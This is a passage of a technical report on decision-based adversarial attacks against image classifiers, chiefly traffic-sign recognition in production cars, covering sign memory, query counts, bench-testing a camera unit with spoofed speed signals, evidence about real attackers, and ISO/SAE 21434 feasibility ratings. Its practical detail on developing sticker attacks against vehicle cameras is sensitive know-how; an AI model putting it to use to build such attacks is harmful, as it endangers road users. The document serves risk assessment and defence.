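| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Showing a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 0% | 40% |
| 20% | Almost 0% | 89% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |

An attack that hides a sign in 90% of video frames would be considered very successful in a paper, but the car would still recognise the sign on about two drives out of three. A false sign that fools the system in only a fifth of frames would usually appear on the dashboard.

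#### Unequal distances and speeds

An attack rarely works equally well at every distance. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the approach into $N$ ranges and measure the success rate $p_i$ in each one:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}, \qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k, \qquad k = \frac{d}{Nvt}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance at which the car first recognises the sign, $v$ is the car's speed, and $t$ is the time the car needs to store a sign in memory. The exponent $k$ is the number of separate moments in each range.

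The formula was applied to tests in which the attacker had full access to a research model. The averages in the middle column treat all distances alike.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE worked in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres of the sign but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. A car that remembers earlier frames would almost certainly recognise the sign at the longer distance, so the attack's success at close range would come too late.

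These estimates depend heavily on $t$. The experiments showed only that one second is long enough, so Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. At 30 mph, a car covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. If an attack succeeded at 90% of moments, its chance of hiding the sign over that whole distance would be 79% with $t$ at 1 second, but below 1% with $t$ at 0.05 seconds.

The cars in the rooftop tests drove at 5 mph and took about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign. At 30 mph, a car would take less than four seconds and have fewer chances to recognise the sign. The low speed may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on an ordinary road.

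#### When the moments aren't independent

Successive frames look alike, so an attack's results on them are unlikely to be independent. A sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres will probably still fool it at 19, and a change in the light can affect the results throughout the vehicle's approach.

Suppose an attack meant to hide a sign works at every moment on nine drives out of ten and never on the tenth. Its average success per moment is 90%, and its chance of hiding the sign is also 90%, not the 35% that the formula gives for ten independent moments. If an attack meant to create a false sign worked at every moment on a fifth of drives and never on the others, the sign's chance of appearing would be 20%, not the 89% that the formula gives.

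When results at different moments tend to rise and fall together, the true value usually lies between these extremes, so hiding a sign is easier and creating a false one is harder than the formula implies. A system that requires several matching readings before storing a sign would also need a different formula.

Memory can't fully explain why the hiding attacks failed on the four cars. C1 had no memory for signs, yet none of the attacks worked on it. C2 remembered stop signs, yet its stop-sign function was the only one that any attack fooled. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as a possible major factor. The substitute models may have been too different from the ones in the cars.

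When an attack turns one sign into another, as the stickers in *GRAPHITE* do, a car might read 25 mph from far away and 45 mph from nearby. The attack has to work close to the sign if the later reading replaces the earlier one, but at a distance if the car keeps its first reading. The study didn't test which reading the cars use.

#### What memory does to a search

The car's memory also determines how much a decision-based attacker can learn from each drive. Suppose better stickers raise the chance of hiding a sign from 30% to 50% at each of ten independent moments. The chance of hiding it for the whole drive rises from 0.0006% to 0.1%. With either design, the attacker would see the car recognise the sign on nearly every drive, and could not tell that the second was better.

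An attacker learns more from each test drive when designing a false sign than when trying to hide a real one. If a design change raises the chance that the false sign appears at any given moment from 2% to 5%, the chance that it appears at least once during a drive rises from 18% to 40%, and a few dozen drives with each design could reveal the difference. Searching for a design on a real car therefore looks more practical for false signs than for hidden ones.

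### False signs on two production cars

A later study by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested false signs on production cars. They used an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or advertising, then adjusted them until a research detector identified them as a particular road sign, while suppressing anything a person could read, such as the word "STOP".

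The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two production cars from leading brands past them. The pictures were meant to make the cars display either a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign. The posters stood either directly in front of the car or off to the side, and each car made ten passes for each arrangement. A person in the back seat watched the displays, and the false sign appeared on 97% of all passes.

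That is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, and the direction of the difference fits the formulas for memory. But the two studies used different attacks, different signs and probably different cars, so memory may account for only part of the gap. Ma and colleagues also had a better transfer attack. In simulated tests, their false stop signs fooled eight research detectors 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB's.

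Most people would not mistake the posters for real signs but might find them odd. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the picture showed a real sign, and 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life.

The road test measured what the cars displayed but not whether they braked. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, where a car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs. The attack was again a transfer attack, with no search on the production cars.

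### How long would a search on a real car take?

Suppose one physical trial takes two minutes, which covers driving past the sign, checking the display, returning to the start and often putting up a new design. This is slightly optimistic, since 42 runs in the four-car study took over two hours per car, or about three minutes each. The researchers also had all their signs ready, whereas an attacker searching for a design that works would have to print a new sign for every change.

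The table applies the two-minute figure to several query counts. The last column is for an attacker who works three hours a day, as the researchers did to keep the light similar.

| Number of queries | Without a break | Three hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20, roughly DPAttack's median on commercial services | 40 minutes | One afternoon |
| 572, the cheapest version of *GRAPHITE* | 19 hours | About a week |
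| 131,000, the stickers for the real stop sign | Six months | Four years |
| 1.2 million, the Boundary Attack until it converged | Over four and a half years | 37 years |

DPAttack's figure of twenty trials, which would be easy to arrange, comes from faint changes to every pixel of a digital photograph. Printing the pattern and photographing it would probably destroy much of it. The four-car study found two sticker designs that fooled C2's stop-sign function in only 18 runs, but the researchers had developed them using substitute models rather than by searching on the car.

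The attack on the stop sign used 131,000 queries, but it would probably take far fewer drives. Feng and colleagues used 100 queries to measure each candidate, so they tested only about 1,300 candidates. A car sees a sign from many distances in a single pass, and at one pass per candidate, testing all 1,300 would take 44 hours. However, the attacker would learn much less from each pass, because the car's display shows only whether it recognised a sign, while the simulation returns a number from 0 to 100.

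The attacker may also have to wait between trials for the car's memory to clear. On three of the four cars, a stored sign could affect the next trial if the attacker turned back before passing it. Ma and colleagues moved the car away after each pass and made sure its memory was clear before starting again.

### Moving the search to a workbench

An attacker can avoid driving by buying the camera unit and showing it images on a screen. At an assumed speed of one query per second, 131,000 queries would take about 36 hours.

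The way cars display signs makes that speed hard to reach. The three cars that could read speed limits displayed a new limit only when they were halfway past the sign. They also kept a sign in memory for at least a minute while standing still. A unit on a workbench whose inputs indicate that it is parked might therefore never report the sign, or might keep reporting an old one. The attacker would have to supply false signals for speed and movement, restart the unit between queries, or read its internal messages.

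If each query needed a ten-second simulated approach, 131,000 queries would take 15 days and 1.2 million would take over four and a half months. That is still much faster than driving each approach, and the equipment could run unattended overnight.

The finished design would still need testing outdoors, because a screen can't match the brightness of sunlight, but this takes only a few drives. For example, an attacker could use thousands of queries on the bench to narrow the search to 20 designs, then print them all and test each one on a real car in one afternoon.

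## Do real attackers use these methods, and how should the risk be rated?

Building the workbench described above could take a skilled person months, while anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign. If criminals usually have an easier way to get what they want, decision-based attacks may matter much more to researchers than to anyone else.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that attackers often have easier options than adversarial attacks. For example, someone who can secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. Malware writers can get past antivirus software with ready-made tools that scramble a program's code. Both examples concern attackers who know everything about the model, so they don't show whether the same is true for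 attackers who see only its answers. Raff and colleagues rate black-box evasion as "realistic" because the attacker needs only ordinary access to the service, but they consider its probability low.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) quotes a similar view from Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. He argued that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common pattern, not optimising an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when many attacks that are more common already get past its detectors.

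### Frauds and demonstrations

Vassilev and colleagues describe several real-world attacks. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks it ran for US state workforce agencies. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed pictures and videos of someone else to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. The figure does not show how many succeeded. In a 2022 case, federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driver's licences through ID.me's check, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

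Raff and colleagues also describe a fraud against a Chinese government tax office. The criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check, then issued fraudulent invoices worth $77 million.

These cases show that people attack recognition systems for money and sometimes succeed, but they don't fit the definition of an adversarial example well. A good deepfake of an identity theft victim looks like the victim to people too, so a model that reports a match is comparing the two faces correctly. It fails to detect that no real person is in front of the camera.

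Researchers have come closer to the methods in Section 3 by evading Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email filter, but Vassilev and colleagues class these as demonstrations that didn't lead to attacks by criminals. Raff and colleagues examined eight well-known cases, and the tax fraud is the only one that criminals committed. The others are experiments, vulnerability reports, a data leak and a dispute between Google and Microsoft over search results.

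### What 100 phishing pages can prove

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial phishing detector. Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords, and the detector uses several image classifiers to catch them, for example by recognising logos. In July 2022, it analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain, so human analysts had to check them. Two of the researchers went through the uncertain pages and stopped after looking at 4,600, when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

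The phishers used simple tactics. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20. They used masking on only three pages. The counts for all the tactics add up to 147, so some pages combined more than one tactic.

Vassilev and colleagues conclude from this study that attackers "do not employ optimization-based attacks". Apruzzese and colleagues consider gradient-based methods unlikely but write that they can't be certain, because a finished page rarely reveals how someone made it.

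The 100 pages were not a random sample. The analysts never saw pages that the detector confidently accepted, so the study leaves out the most successful attacks. In a random sample of that size, finding no optimised changes would suggest that optimisation accounted for less than about 3% of such pages, provided the researchers could recognise those changes reliably. However, decision-based methods tend to stop just past the decision boundary, where a detector is likely to be uncertain. If phishers often used these methods, some of the results should have turned up among the uncertain pages.

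The phishers also had little chance to run a long search. To learn the detector's decision, they would have had to subscribe to the company's security product, open their own page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

### Trying until something gets through

The study's title refers to gradients, which decision-based attackers don't need from the target. A phisher who blurs a logo, sees the page blocked and blurs it more is already using the target's decisions to guide a search. HopSkipJump differs in how it chooses the next attempt. The threat model is realistic because a patient person can carry out such a search with only yes/no answers. This doesn't show that criminals run the published algorithms, and the study examined finished pages, not the attempts that came before them.

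Another argument for taking the algorithms seriously is that they now need few queries, with a median of just over 20 in one test on commercial services. Criminals might prefer automation for tasks like the one in a 2021 competition, where contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked. Apruzzese and colleagues report that four teams got every page past every detector, though the contest wasn't decision-only because the detectors returned probabilities.

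| Final rank | Queries | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 42 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Not stated |

Teams ranked higher for using fewer queries. The two winners relied on expert knowledge of web pages and spent part of the six weeks watching their rivals. The fourth-place team probably automated its search and did little manual work. At Clarifai's price, 9,982 queries would cost about $32, much less than two experts' time.

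But cheap queries remove only some of an attacker's obstacles. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe the classifier that blocks a forbidden picture on Facebook as the last of four layers. The earlier layers check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual patterns of activity. The automation layer is meant to stop the rapid, repeated querying these attacks need. A blocked attacker typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same upload may get different responses. If Berlin is right about where criminals' costs lie, a more efficient search won't change their plans much.

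Defenders can also argue that undetected attacks leave no record, but this can't show that these attacks are common, because the same could be said of any attack that no one has ever seen. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These counts are a minimum, because a successful attack may go unnoticed or look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

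A more specific problem is that the criminal cases above date from 2022 or earlier, before the latest fall in query counts. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), also a test by researchers, suggests that criminals might instead use fuzzing, which means trying random changes and keeping the best. That would be a search much like the ones in Section 3, but the paper offers it only as a possibility.

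### Five factors in the vehicle standard

Vehicle makers can't wait for reliable crime statistics before rating the risk, because a United Nations regulation requires a cybersecurity risk assessment before a vehicle type can be approved. The standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to carry one out. The assessor rates how feasible an attack is and how much harm it would do, then combines the two into a risk value from 1 to 5.

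The standard doesn't require one particular way of rating feasibility. One of its examples adds up points for five factors, which Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list as follows:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
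| Knowledge of the item or component | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, so the attack takes little effort. A total of 14 to 19 means medium feasibility, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) defines an "item" as a component or set of components that performs a vehicle-level function, such as reading signs. Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.

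None of the five factors covers whether a system returns scores or only decisions. The difference affects the total indirectly, mainly if extra queries take the attacker past one of the time limits.

### Two illustrative ratings

*SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) already uses the standard to classify published attacks on vehicle cameras. Applying it to an upload filter is less conventional, since ISO/SAE (2021) wrote it for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, but the five factors make sense for both.

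The first column of ratings below is for an attacker who wants to get a particular forbidden picture past a website that answers only "allowed" or "blocked". The second is for the owner of a parked car who shows signs to its camera, looking for a sticker design that makes the car display the wrong speed limit. The ratings are illustrative judgements, not official assessments.

| Factor | Upload filter | Sign reader in a parked car |
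|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 8 | 30 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low |

The attacker on the website can adapt published code and run it on an ordinary computer. The week includes time to spread a few hundred queries over several accounts to avoid suspension. The risk of suspension is also why the window of opportunity is rated only moderate.

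The car's owner has no time limit but a much harder job, because a parked car may need false speed and movement signals. Producing them takes special equipment and some knowledge of the car's internal messages.

If the filter returned scores instead of a yes/no answer, the attack might take only a day. The total would fall from 8 to 7, and the feasibility rating would still be high. Access to scores could matter more in the car, because the points for time jump from 4 to 17 when an attack takes more than a month. If scores let the owner finish within a month, the total would be 17 and the feasibility rating medium.

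#### The second person to try it

The car's rating also depends heavily on what others have already published. If someone published the complete procedure, including the false signals, a proficient owner could repeat the 131,000-query search in about two weeks, at ten seconds per query. The attack would then score 4 points for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment, which would lower the total from 30 to 11 and raise the feasibility from very low to high.

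Breier and Hou found the same effect when they rated attacks on vehicle hardware. One attack, which disturbs a chip with an electromagnetic pulse, could get any of the four ratings, depending on whether the method was already public and who had access to the car. For an attack with major impact, the risk value ranged from 1 to 4.

A stranger who has only minutes or hours with someone else's car would get 10 points for a difficult window of opportunity. That raises the total for the published procedure from 11 to 21, which rates its feasibility as low. Even a low rating seems to overstate the feasibility, since nobody can run a two-week search in a few hours. Adding points treats a missing opportunity as extra effort, but it may be impossible to make up for it with any amount of effort.

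However, the stranger doesn't need the victim's car. Breier and Hou point out that an attacker can study a unit of the same type for as long as they like. If the sticker design also works on other cars of that type, the attacker can develop it on their own car and then put the stickers on a public sign. The window of opportunity for the search should then be rated as unlimited, and the attacker needs only a short visit to the sign to apply the stickers.

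The standard's simplest example would take none of this into account, because it rates every attack over a network as high and every attack that needs physical access as very low. A sticker on a road sign doesn't fit either category neatly, because the attacker never touches the targeted car. Another example uses a formula from a common scoring system for software flaws, and Breier and Hou calculate that this formula also rates every attack requiring physical access as very low.

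#### Counting the cheaper way

The formal rating also accounts for the objection that criminals have easier methods. If several attacks lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the highest feasibility. Cropping or blurring a forbidden picture by hand, which a layman can do, might score 0 on everything except the moderate window of opportunity, for a total of 4. Stopping automated searches would then leave the website's rating at high, because the manual method would still be available.

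Which methods count depends on how the harm is defined. Putting a bag over a stop sign is an easy way to keep a car from stopping, but it doesn't count if the harm is defined as the car misreading a sign that people read correctly. The sticker attack can cause that harm, so under that definition it needs its own rating.

### When is a defence worth its cost?

Feasibility doesn't include whether anyone wants to carry out the attack. Raff and colleagues approach the decision from the other side, by asking how common attacks must be before a robust model is worth having. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, $A$ the ordinary model's accuracy and $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up. An ordinary error costs $c_n$, and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Leaving out training costs, their model favours the robust version when

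$$p\,c_a\,(A-z) > (1-p)\,c_n\,z.$$

The left side is the harm avoided when attacks no longer work, and the right side is the harm from extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. For adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 network in Section 5, $A$ is 0.948 and $z$ is 0.078. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, attacks must make up more than 8.2% of all inputs to justify adversarial training. If a successful attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.09%, or one input in 1,100.

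The real thresholds are higher, because the formula assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on ordinary inputs. Training the robust model also costs money.

The phishing study gives a rough estimate of $p$ for one service. If the unexamined half of the uncertain pages resembled the rest, the detector received about 200 evasive pages that month. Out of at least 200,000 inputs, that is 0.1% or less, not counting evasive pages that the detector confidently accepted. Adversarial training against faint changes would not help much with most of the roughly 200 pages, because their logos were blurred, cropped or missing.

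Raff and colleagues also recommend having people check a random sample of the model's answers, which can give a provider a better estimate. If they checked 3,000 inputs and found no attacks, the provider could be about 95% confident that attacks made up less than 0.1% of all inputs. Unlike a review of uncertain cases, a random check would include inputs that fooled the model completely, although the checkers would still have to recognise them.
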